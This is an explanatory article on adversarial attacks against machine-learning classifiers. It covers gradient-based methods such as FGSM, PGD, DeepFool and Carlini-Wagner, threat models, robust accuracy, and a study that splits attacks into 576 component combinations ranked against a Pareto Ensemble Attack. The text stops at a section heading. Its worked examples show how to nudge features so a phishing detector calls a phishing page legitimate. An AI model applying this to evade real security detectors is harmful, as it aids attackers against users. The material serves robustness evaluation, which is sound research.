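# How far adversarial attack results depend on domain, model robustness and threat model

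## Adversarial examples, threat models and attack strength

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. Attackers can change phishing pages and malicious programs in the same way, and they have an obvious motive to do so. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who produced such an input from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

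An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing adversarial examples. Researchers have published many attacks and use them mostly to test models, by running an attack against a model and counting the inputs the model still gets right. A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, so anyone judging how safe a classifier is needs to know whether an attack that works well on one dataset and model also works well on others.

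### From scores to a changed input

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, called features. For an image these are pixel intensities; for a web page they might include the length of the address. The model computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

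Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each parameter. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry per input feature, and the entry's sign shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every feature in the direction that raises the loss.

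A made-up phishing detector uses three features, each between 0 and 1. Its logit for "phishing" is $x_1 + 3x_3$ and its logit for "legitimate" is $2x_2 + 1.2$. A phishing page with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores 2.3 for "phishing" and 2.0 for "legitimate", so the detector catches it. The loss on this page rises if $x_2$ goes up or if $x_1$ or $x_3$ goes down. Changing each feature by 0.06 in those directions gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.54). The logits are now 2.06 and 2.12, so the detector classifies the page as legitimate.

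Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the size of the step, which is the same for every feature. They also explained why such a small step can change the output so much. In a linear model, the effects of changing each feature add up. With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, a step of $\varepsilon$ moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The gap between the toy detector's two logits has three weights of average size 2, so a step of 0.06 moves it by 0.36. With the 3,072 features of a small colour image and weights of the same size, a step of about 0.00005 would close the original gap of 0.3. Neighbouring brightness levels in an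 ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, which is roughly eighty times the size of that step.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. On handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. But a deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the initial direction can become wrong partway through a large step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard example, also moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

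### Two search problems and four norms

An attacker may want the smallest change that works. With $\delta$ for the change and $f_c$ for the logit of class $c$, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this minimum-norm problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The first condition is that the correct class no longer has the highest logit. The second keeps the altered input valid by requiring all $d$ features to be between 0 and 1.

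Alternatively the attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for any misclassification within it. Misclassification is a yes-or-no affair with no slope to follow, so fixed-budget attacks go after the loss instead:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change to each input and returns its size. A fixed-budget attack returns success or failure at one limit, $\varepsilon$, and does not try to keep the change smaller than that. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022), which built and compared 576 attacks, combines the two goals by seeking the smallest change that succeeds within a limit the attacker sets.

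The bars around $\delta$ stand for a perturbation norm, which measures the size of a change. Four norms are in common use, and which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm.

| Norm | Rule | Change of (0.3, 0, −0.1) | Change of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 0.32 | 0.35 |
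| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The form of a good attack therefore depends on the norm. On the toy detector, the smallest successful ℓ∞ change shifts all three features by just over 0.05. The smallest successful ℓ1 change reduces only the feature with the largest weight, by just over 0.1.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm captures exactly what a person would notice in an image. In other domains, the connection between norms and human perception is even weaker. For example, a malware writer needs the program to keep working after the change, and may not care how large the change is.

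### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

A threat model fully describes the attacker a defence faces, and a norm and a budget are part of that description. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Both can use gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, which computes the loss for the desired class and steps to lower it, changing the plus sign in the formula above to a minus. An untargeted attack should be easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but Carlini and colleagues advise testers to try both. Lowering the correct class's score and raising another's are different searches, and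 the second sometimes succeeds when the first fails.

Capabilities cover what the attacker may change, by how much and, in some threat models, how much computing time the attack may take. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model and its parameters, so can compute the gradient. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and read the probabilities or the predicted class. However, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting examples against the real target. These transfer attacks work because adversarial examples often fool more than one model. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that examples made for one network could mislead others trained on entirely separate data.

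Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests as the default, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one. The reverse does not follow. A robustness claim can be tested only if it states both the norm and the attacker's access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers a template for a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

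### Robust accuracy and how training can raise it

The percentage in such a claim is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify input $x_i$, and there are $N$ inputs, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,]$$

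where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the accuracy-budget curve. Suppose five test inputs have smallest changes of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.11. The model gets the first one wrong with no attack at all, so the curve starts at 80%. It stands at 60% for a budget of 0.03, at 20% for 0.05, and reaches zero at 0.11.

A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in one run, since the distances it finds only need to be sorted. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget, or a binary search on each input. The full curve is worth the extra effort. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) drew curves for eight models of small colour photographs and concluded that a comparison at one chosen budget cannot fully show how a model performs. Scionis and colleagues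 still criticised benchmarks for this in 2026, because the curves of two models can cross, and which model ranks higher then depends on the chosen $\varepsilon$.

Adversarial training is one of the most effective ways to raise the curve. For each batch of training inputs, the procedure attacks the current model, replaces the inputs with the resulting adversarial examples, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters as usual. It has to keep generating new examples because old ones become less effective as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave altered and unaltered inputs equal weight, and error under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

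Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure the form that Sheatsley and colleagues also use:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, here PGD. The outer minimum trains the parameters $\theta$ as usual, but on the examples the attack returns. Against the strongest white-box attacks tested, networks trained this way kept 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Models trained this way are called robust, and models with ordinary training are called non-robust. "Robust" is a relative term, since the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack.

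### Why attacks overestimate robustness

Each of these percentages depends on the attack used to measure it, and any error from a weak attack overstates robustness. An attack that finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.04 proves that one exists there, but closer ones may exist too. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The reported distance is therefore never below the true minimum, and the robust accuracy computed from it is never below the true figure for those inputs. For example, if a weaker attack on the five inputs above misses the change of 0.02 and finds one of 0.04 instead, the measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is 80%, while the true figure is 60%.

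The toy detector is an exception because it is a linear model with two classes, for which the gradient-sign step is the worst ℓ∞ change of a given size. A step of 0.04 fails, so no change of that size can succeed. This reasoning doesn't hold for deep networks, where a poor search can miss successful changes much smaller than the ones it tried. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. When they used optimisation to find changes about one-sixteenth as strong, the network classified none of the digits correctly.

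Weak attacks have unintentionally made some defences look stronger than they were. Around 2016, a training method called defensive distillation looked very promising because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks that succeeded on every image, which showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. A defence can also make a model's gradients useless to attacks that follow them, without removing any adversarial examples. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test.

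Sometimes an attack performs poorly because of how it was implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack from different libraries on CIFAR-10 and scored each version by how close it came to the best results from all the attacks they tried. One version scored 90.9% and another 26%.

A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The failure of a properly run PGD attack is therefore fairly informative for models like theirs, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist. Two simple checks help show whether an attack is working properly. Doubling the number of steps should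 change the result little, and the attack should succeed on every input when there is no limit on the size of the perturbation. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that proofs could certify only small amounts of robustness, often orders of magnitude less than the best heuristic defences seemed to have, and only for the specific inputs examined.

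### Absolute results and rankings

Measured robust accuracy depends on the setting. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Larger attack budgets lower robust accuracy, and adversarial training raises it.

Evidence that accuracy under attack varies between datasets does not, by itself, show whether the strongest attack varies too. Suppose attack A leaves a model with 40% accuracy on one dataset and 10% on another, while attack B leaves it with 50% and 20%. Accuracy differs greatly between the datasets, but A is the stronger attack on both. Conversely, B could overtake A on another dataset even if average accuracy hardly changed.

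If the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues is right, PGD should be the strongest attack or close to it wherever an attacker uses gradients under an ℓ∞ limit. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, wrote that no attack is strongest everywhere, because each makes assumptions that some models may not meet. Sheatsley and colleagues tested attacks on seven datasets, against robust and non-robust models, and under three norms, and found that the attacks' relative performance depended heavily on all three factors. They tested only untargeted white-box attacks. They expected targeted goals to change the absolute results but leave the rankings much the same, though they did not check.

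If attacks ranked the same in every domain, a tester could identify the best one once, on photographs, and then use it on phishing pages or network traffic. Otherwise, the borrowed attack may be weak there and make the model look more robust than it is.

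## The components of an attack and how they combine

Two named attacks usually differ in several ways at once, so if one does better on photographs and the other on network traffic, we can't tell from their names which difference mattered. In a study whose final version appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023, Sheatsley and colleagues described each of eight well-known attacks as a set of choices from a shared list of options.

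An attack's components are divided into the surface, which turns the model's gradients into a direction of change, and the traveler, which moves the input along that direction. At each step, the surface measures how the model responds to every feature, weights those responses with a loss, may rescore them with a saliency map, and fits the result to a norm. The traveler's optimiser then changes the input. The traveler can also prepare the input before the first step.

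### The Jacobian and four losses

Every surface starts from the Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per class and one column per feature. The entry $J_{j,i}$ is the rate at which the logit of class $j$ changes as feature $i$ increases. The toy phishing detector has the logits $x_1 + 3x_3$ for "phishing" and $2x_2 + 1.2$ for "legitimate", so its rows are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0). A deep network's rows vary with the input, so the attack recomputes them at each step.

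The full table is expensive. For the 3,072 features and ten classes of CIFAR-10 it has 30,720 entries. Attacks that follow a loss avoid most of the work, since they need only a weighted sum of the rows:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} \, J_j$$

Here $J_j$ is the row for class $j$. Software computes this sum in one backward pass, while an attack that needs each row separately normally takes one pass per class. Sheatsley and colleagues say that earlier researchers had largely overlooked this extra computation.

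The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The weight on the correct class's row is $p_y - 1$, and the weight on any other row is the probability of that row's class. The detector gives its phishing page a 57% probability of being phishing, so the weights are about −0.43 on the phishing row and 0.43 on the other, and the gradient is about (−0.43, 0.85, −1.28).

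These weights shrink as the model becomes more confident. If the correct logit of a two-class model leads by 30, both weights are about $10^{-13}$ in size, and rounding can wipe out the gradient. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{f_y - \max_{j \neq y} f_j}{f_{\pi_1} - f_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. If the logits are 9, 6 and 3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by ten makes the model more confident and cuts cross-entropy from 0.05 to about $10^{-13}$, but the DLR loss stays at −0.5. It becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

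The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, but some of the seven datasets have only two classes, so Sheatsley and colleagues used the second-largest instead. Taken literally, this makes the two logit gaps in the loss's ratio equal for every correctly classified input. The loss is then stuck at −1, and an attack on the phishing dataset, for example, gets a gradient of zero unless the code adds something to the denominator.

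The Carlini-Wagner loss includes the size of the change:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \|\delta\|_p^p + c \cdot \max\left(f_y - \max_{j \neq y} f_j,\; 0\right)$$

The attacker lowers this loss instead of raising it. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the second term is positive, and lowering it moves the input towards a wrong class. Once the model is wrong, that term is zero and only the first remains, so further steps shrink the change to the input. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

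The identity loss is the correct class's logit, $f_y$, which the attacker also lowers. Sheatsley and colleagues added it so that attacks without a loss of their own would fit the scheme. By itself, it does not depend on the other classes' logits. On the toy detector, an attack using it would lower $x_1$ and $x_3$ but leave $x_2$ unchanged, so it would need an ℓ∞ change of just over 0.075, when just over 0.05 is enough.

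### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores features using separate rows of the Jacobian. The Jacobian saliency map comes from an attack called the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA) and favours features that hurt the correct class and help the others at the same time:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sgn}(J_{y,i}) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{j \neq y} J_{j,i}\right) \\ |J_{y,i}| \cdot \sum_{j \neq y} J_{j,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

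Suppose the correct class's row is (2, 1, −1) and the other rows add up to (−1, 3, 2). The scores are −2, 0 and 2, so the attack should lower the first feature or raise the third. The middle feature scores zero because increasing it raises both the correct class and the other classes combined, even though it raises the others three times as fast. On the toy detector, every feature scores zero because each one affects only one of the two logits. An attack using this map would leave the input unchanged, although a single gradient-sign step defeats the detector.

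DeepFool, another of the eight attacks, aims for the nearest decision boundary, where the correct class and a wrong class tie. Its map estimates the distance to each wrong class $j$ as $|f_y - f_j| / \|J_y - J_j\|_q$, where $q = p/(p-1)$, and picks the closest class, $k$. It then computes

$$S = \frac{|f_y - f_k|}{\|J_y - J_k\|_q^q} \cdot |J_y - J_k|^{q-1} \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_y - J_k)$$

For the ℓ2 norm, $q$ is 2 and the formula becomes the difference between the two rows, multiplied by the logit gap and divided by the squared length of that difference. Subtracting $S$ from the input should bring it to the boundary. On the toy detector, the difference is (1, −2, 3), its squared length is 14 and the gap is 0.3, so the change is about (−0.021, 0.043, −0.064). The two logits then tie exactly, and moving any further in that direction makes the attack succeed. Because the detector is linear,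 no shorter ℓ2 change reaches the boundary. A deep network's boundary curves, so DeepFool must repeat the estimate from each new point.

An attack can also do without a saliency map and pass the loss gradient on unchanged. PGD does this.

### Fitting the direction to a norm

The last layer of the surface takes the vector it receives, $g$, and produces the direction $s$ in which the input will move:

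$$\ell_\infty:\; s = \mathrm{sgn}(g) \qquad \ell_2:\; s = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad \ell_0:\; s_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sgn}(g_i) & \text{if } i = \arg\max |g| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, an attacker might want to raise a loss whose gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2). The gradient's length is 0.7, so the ℓ2 layer divides each entry by 0.7. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the layers give the following steps.

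| Norm layer | Direction | Change to the input | Approximate rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | (0.86, −0.43, 0.29) | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.07 |
| ℓ0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.06 |

The rise in the loss is the sum, over all features, of the gradient multiplied by the change. The ℓ∞ step raises the loss most, but its Euclidean length is 0.17, compared with 0.1 for the other two steps. If the size of an attack is measured by its largest single change, moving every feature by the full amount does not make the attack larger. If size is measured by Euclidean length, features with steeper slopes should change more. If size is the number of features altered, the attack should change the feature with the steepest slope first.

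Sheatsley and colleagues did not build an ℓ1 layer because, they say, attacks have broadly settled on the other three norms. They suggest that other distance measures could also be used here, such as LPIPS, which is learned and estimates how different two images look.

### Preparing the input

Before the first step, the traveler may shift the input at random. Random restart adds a separate random number to each feature, drawn evenly from the range the budget allows:

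$$x \leftarrow x + \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

An attack that follows the gradient from the original input can reach a point where every small step makes the loss worse, even though a better point exists elsewhere within the budget. Random restart may avoid this by starting the attack from a different point. Despite its name, it acts only once in each run. It also suits some norms better than others. Under ℓ0, a random shift uses up most of the budget before the attack begins because it alters practically every feature.

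The other preparation, change of variables, keeps every feature between 0 and 1. Most attacks do this by clipping, which means resetting any feature that overshoots to the nearest limit. Clipping can interfere with some optimisers, so Carlini and Wagner replaced the input with a new variable $w$ that can take any value:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

A $w$ of 0 gives a feature value of 0.5, a $w$ of 1 gives 0.88, and a $w$ of 3 gives 0.9975. However large $w$ is, the feature never passes 1. But equal steps in $w$ no longer produce equal steps in the input. For the same step in $w$, the feature moves about a hundredth as far near $w = 3$ as it does near $w = 0$. If the ℓ∞ layer then moves every $w$ by the same amount, the features move by very different amounts, which defeats the purpose of that layer.

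### Four optimisers

The optimiser turns the direction into a new input. The simplest option is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha s_i$$

The name comes from model training, where each step uses a random batch of data, but the optimiser involves no randomness here. Attacks that lower their loss reverse the sign. If the attack takes $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ under ℓ∞, the total change cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. With larger steps, it has to clip the change back to the budget, as *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) explains for sign-based attacks. Even this simple optimiser can greatly reduce accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues cite an earlier result in which three steps of size 0.01 cut the accuracy of leading classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to about 2%.

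Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, adjusts the step separately for each feature. It keeps a running average $m$ of past directions and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m_i = \beta_1 m_{i-1} + (1-\beta_1)s_i, \quad v_i = \beta_2 v_{i-1} + (1-\beta_2)s_i^2, \quad x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \tau}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly older values fade from the averages. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any component can feed the next, but one can change the effect of another, as when Adam partly undoes the norm layer. On the first step, the corrected averages are $s$ and $s^2$, so Adam divides each entry by its size. The ℓ2 direction (0.86, −0.43, 0.29) becomes (1, −1, 1), the same as under ℓ∞.

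Momentum Best Start combines the new direction with the previous movement:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\,\alpha s_i + (1-\eta)(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

With $\eta$ at 0.75, a feature that moved by 0.02 last time and has a new step of 0.04 moves by 0.035. The optimiser also adapts its step size. *Adversarial Machine Learning (aml)*, the guide to a later code library by the same researchers, describes how. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the step size starts at the whole budget, $\varepsilon$. At each of a series of checkpoints, the attack returns to the best point so far and halves the step size if progress on the loss has stalled.

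Backward SGD tries to keep the change small. It takes an ordinary SGD step, and if the model already misclassifies the input, it moves the result part of the way back to the original:

$$x_{i+1} \leftarrow \beta\,x_{i+1} + (1-\beta)\,x_{\mathrm{org}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.9 and a feature has gone from 0.50 to 0.60, the backward step returns it to 0.59.

### Eight named attacks as rows of choices

Each of the eight attacks is now one row in a table.

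| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Random restart | Change of variables | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | no | no | SGD |
| PGD | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | SGD |
| APGD-CE | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | Momentum Best Start |
| APGD-DLR | DLR | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | Momentum Best Start |
| JSMA | identity | Jacobian | ℓ0 | no | no | SGD |
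| DeepFool | identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | no | no | SGD |
| FAB | identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | no | no | Backward SGD |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | none | ℓ2 | no | yes | Adam |

BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. PGD differs from BIM only in adding a random restart. APGD-CE, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, is PGD with the Momentum Best Start optimiser, and switching its loss to DLR gives APGD-DLR. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, is DeepFool with a different optimiser. FAB and both versions of Auto-PGD come from AutoAttack, a ready-made ensemble of attacks.

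Four of the eight attacks are therefore closely related, each one change away from the next. If all four do well or all four do badly on a dataset, that is weaker evidence than the same result from four independent attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack differs from PGD in every column except the saliency map, so comparing the two cannot show whether the loss, the norm or the optimiser caused a difference in their results.

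### The 576 combinations

Taking one option for each component gives

$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 576$$

attacks, from four losses, three saliency maps, three norms, random restart on or off, change of variables on or off, and four optimisers. That makes 36 surfaces and 16 travelers, with 192 attacks for each norm. The researchers kept the names of the eight known attacks and referred to the rest by number. Attack 171 in the researchers' list, for example, pairs JSMA's ℓ0 layer with the DLR loss and Adam, without a saliency map or any preparation of the input.

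Sheatsley and colleagues describe the other 568 as previously unexplored. That overstates their novelty a little, because some are close to attacks already in use. For example, their scheme counts PGD with an ℓ2 layer as new, although testers had run versions of it for years. Nobody had a particular reason to build most of the combinations, but they allow comparisons that the named attacks don't. To test a loss, a researcher can change only the loss while holding the other five choices fixed, then repeat the comparison in 144 settings.

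Some combinations are less well defined than others. Both saliency maps need a separate row of the Jacobian for each class, but the gradient of a loss such as cross-entropy merges those rows into one. The study's diagram shows the loss gradient as an input to the map, but not how the separate rows are recovered.

The total also depends on which options the researchers include. *MOS-Attack* (2025) lists several further losses, including a boosted cross-entropy with an extra term that grows with the probability of the leading wrong class. Adding that loss would raise the count to 720. *MOS-Attack* also moves a set of candidate examples together, which doesn't fit a scheme that follows one input at a time. The researchers have also changed their own options. In their later library, they dropped change of variables, which they had found brought no improvement, and added a second kind of random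 start that shrinks as the attack finds smaller successful changes. With three options for the start and without the change-of-variables option, the total is 432.

Attacks also differ in which of the inputs visited during the search they return, an important choice that the count does not include. In the later library, JSMA, DeepFool, FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack return the input with the smallest change that caused a misclassification. BIM, PGD and the two versions of Auto-PGD return the input with the best value of the attack's loss, however large the change within the budget. This is the difference between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks, and it can greatly affect any score that rewards small changes.

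### Fidelity to the original attacks

An attack listed in the table may differ from its published version. The 2023 study *Adversarial Machine Learning (aml)* acknowledges taking "certain liberties" with the original techniques, and says that these improve performance or clarity without reducing performance. It gives reasons for most of its changes, but some of them could affect the results.

The Carlini-Wagner attack probably loses most. The original searches for a good value of $c$ by running the attack repeatedly and narrowing the range. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed $c$ at 1.0 because they were also comparing computing time, and the search would have put this attack's time on a different scale from the others. They chose the value from Carlini and Wagner's own tests of how $c$ affects success and the size of the change to the input.

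The right value of $c$ varies between inputs, models and datasets, though. On the toy detector, any $c$ below about 0.043 leaves the page classified as phishing, because the penalty for a larger change outweighs the benefit of narrowing the logit gap while the gap is still above zero. That threshold depends on the size of the gap and the steepness of the logits, so a constant that works well for handwritten digits may work badly for network traffic. If the Carlini-Wagner attack changes rank between two datasets in this study, the fixed constant could be part of the reason, and the original attack might not change rank in the same way.

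Sheatsley and colleagues altered JSMA in several ways. The original saliency map works towards a chosen target class and only raises or only lowers features, while theirs needs no target and can do both. The original also switched pixels fully on or off and selected them in pairs. The researchers judged that these all-or-nothing steps made JSMA look weaker than it could be on many datasets. Their version changes one feature at a time and skips any that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further. They say it was at least as effective as the original, and often more so, but give no figures. If they are right, a poor result for their JSMA would count against the original too.

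The original FAB pulled each step towards the unaltered input and also took the backward step. The study sets the strength of this pull to zero. The pull relies on DeepFool's estimate of the boundary, so it has no counterpart in attacks without that estimate, and FAB's inventors had found that the backward step mattered far more. The study's FAB also has no random start, although the later library has a shrinking random start that is credited to FAB. That library also offers the pull and the search for $c$.

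The researchers say DeepFool's map is the same as in the original attack, but their version may use the map's output differently. The map calculates both a direction and the distance to the boundary. The ℓ2 layer, as written, rescales every vector to length 1 and so discards the distance. On the toy detector, DeepFool's own step has length 0.08 and ends exactly at the boundary. After rescaling, the step's length would depend only on $\alpha$. The later library's guide, however, describes the map as setting its own step size and therefore fixes $\alpha$ at 1 for SGD and Backward SGD. The study's formulas don't show which behaviour its DeepFool and FAB had.

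DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have published variants for norms other than ℓ2, but Sheatsley and colleagues left these out so that all attacks under a given norm would behave consistently. The numbered attack that combines the DeepFool map with an ℓ∞ layer is a different algorithm from the published ℓ∞ version of DeepFool.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's rank of 69th therefore applies only to one implementation with one constant. Comparisons between components are more reliable. All 576 attacks ran in the same framework, so any coding improvement that saved time was available to all of them. This removes much of the variation between libraries that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found.

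The study also covers only some threat models. Sheatsley and colleagues left out targeted attacks because the choice of target has to be justified separately for each domain, and because some classes are harder to attack than others. This omission makes no difference when there are two classes, since there is only one wrong answer, but it can when there are more. For example, if a detector distinguishes several families of malware, an untargeted attack succeeds when the detector mistakes a trojan for spyware, which doesn't help an attacker who needs the program to pass as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that attackers in malware and network intrusion commonly want the model to predict one particular class.

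They restricted the study to white-box attackers because these are the worst case. Their scheme could also cover other attackers. For instance, an attacker without usable gradients could replace the Jacobian with an approximation and keep the other components. The 2023 experiments did not test any such combination.

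## Measuring an attack against the best of a pool

Ranking 576 attacks requires a common measure of strength, and it is hard to choose one because attacks can trade places as the budget grows. Suppose attacks A and B leave the same model with these accuracies:

| Budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Attack B | 100% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Lower of the two | 100% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

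B is stronger at a budget of 0.1, and A is stronger at 0.2 and 0.3. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, discusses two common ways to reduce such a curve to one number. Testers may report the success rate at a chosen budget or the median change an attack needs. At a budget of 0.3, A succeeds on every input and B on 70%, so A looks stronger. But with linear interpolation between the points, B fools the model on half the inputs at a budget of about 0.08 and A at about 0.14, so the median favours B. Neither number shows how close either attack comes to the best achievable result.

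### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

Sheatsley and colleagues call an attack optimal for a threat model if it leaves the lowest accuracy at every budget. None of their 576 attacks did. They therefore defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA), a theoretical attack that uses, at each budget, whichever attack in the pool lowers accuracy most. If $\rho_A(b)$ is the accuracy that attack $A$ leaves at budget $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the pool, then

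$$\rho_{\mathrm{PEA}}(b) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \rho_A(b)$$

The PEA is an upper bound on attack performance, but it appears on a graph as the lower edge of all the curves because a better attack leaves the model with lower accuracy. At each budget, the PEA is the lowest point on any curve. In the table, the bottom row is the PEA for a pool of two. If one attack were best at every budget, its curve would coincide with the PEA. Comparing an attack's curve with the PEA can therefore test whether the attack is already optimal for some application, as some researchers have suggested of PGD.

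An attack's score is the area between its curve and the PEA, and a smaller area is better. With accuracies as fractions and straight lines between the points, the area under A's curve is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.14, since the two end points count half. The area under B's curve is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.15) = 0.14. The area under the PEA, shown in the bottom row, is 0.10, so both attacks score 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04.

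The two attacks tie, though B is clearly the better choice for an attacker limited to a budget of 0.1. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours attacks that do well across the whole range of budgets. An attack that is excellent at a few budgets and poor at the rest gets a large area. The result also depends on where the range ends. If the comparison stopped at a budget of 0.2, the areas would be 0.135 for A and about 0.108 for B, and B would win.

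The PEA has no effect on the order of the attacks. No attack's curve goes below the PEA, so the area between them is the area under the attack's curve minus the area under the PEA, and in any one setting the area under the PEA is the same for every attack. Adding a very strong attack to the pool would make all the other scores worse by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, as long as the range of budgets stayed the same. The PEA does show how much room for improvement an attack has, which a ranking alone doesn't.

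### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

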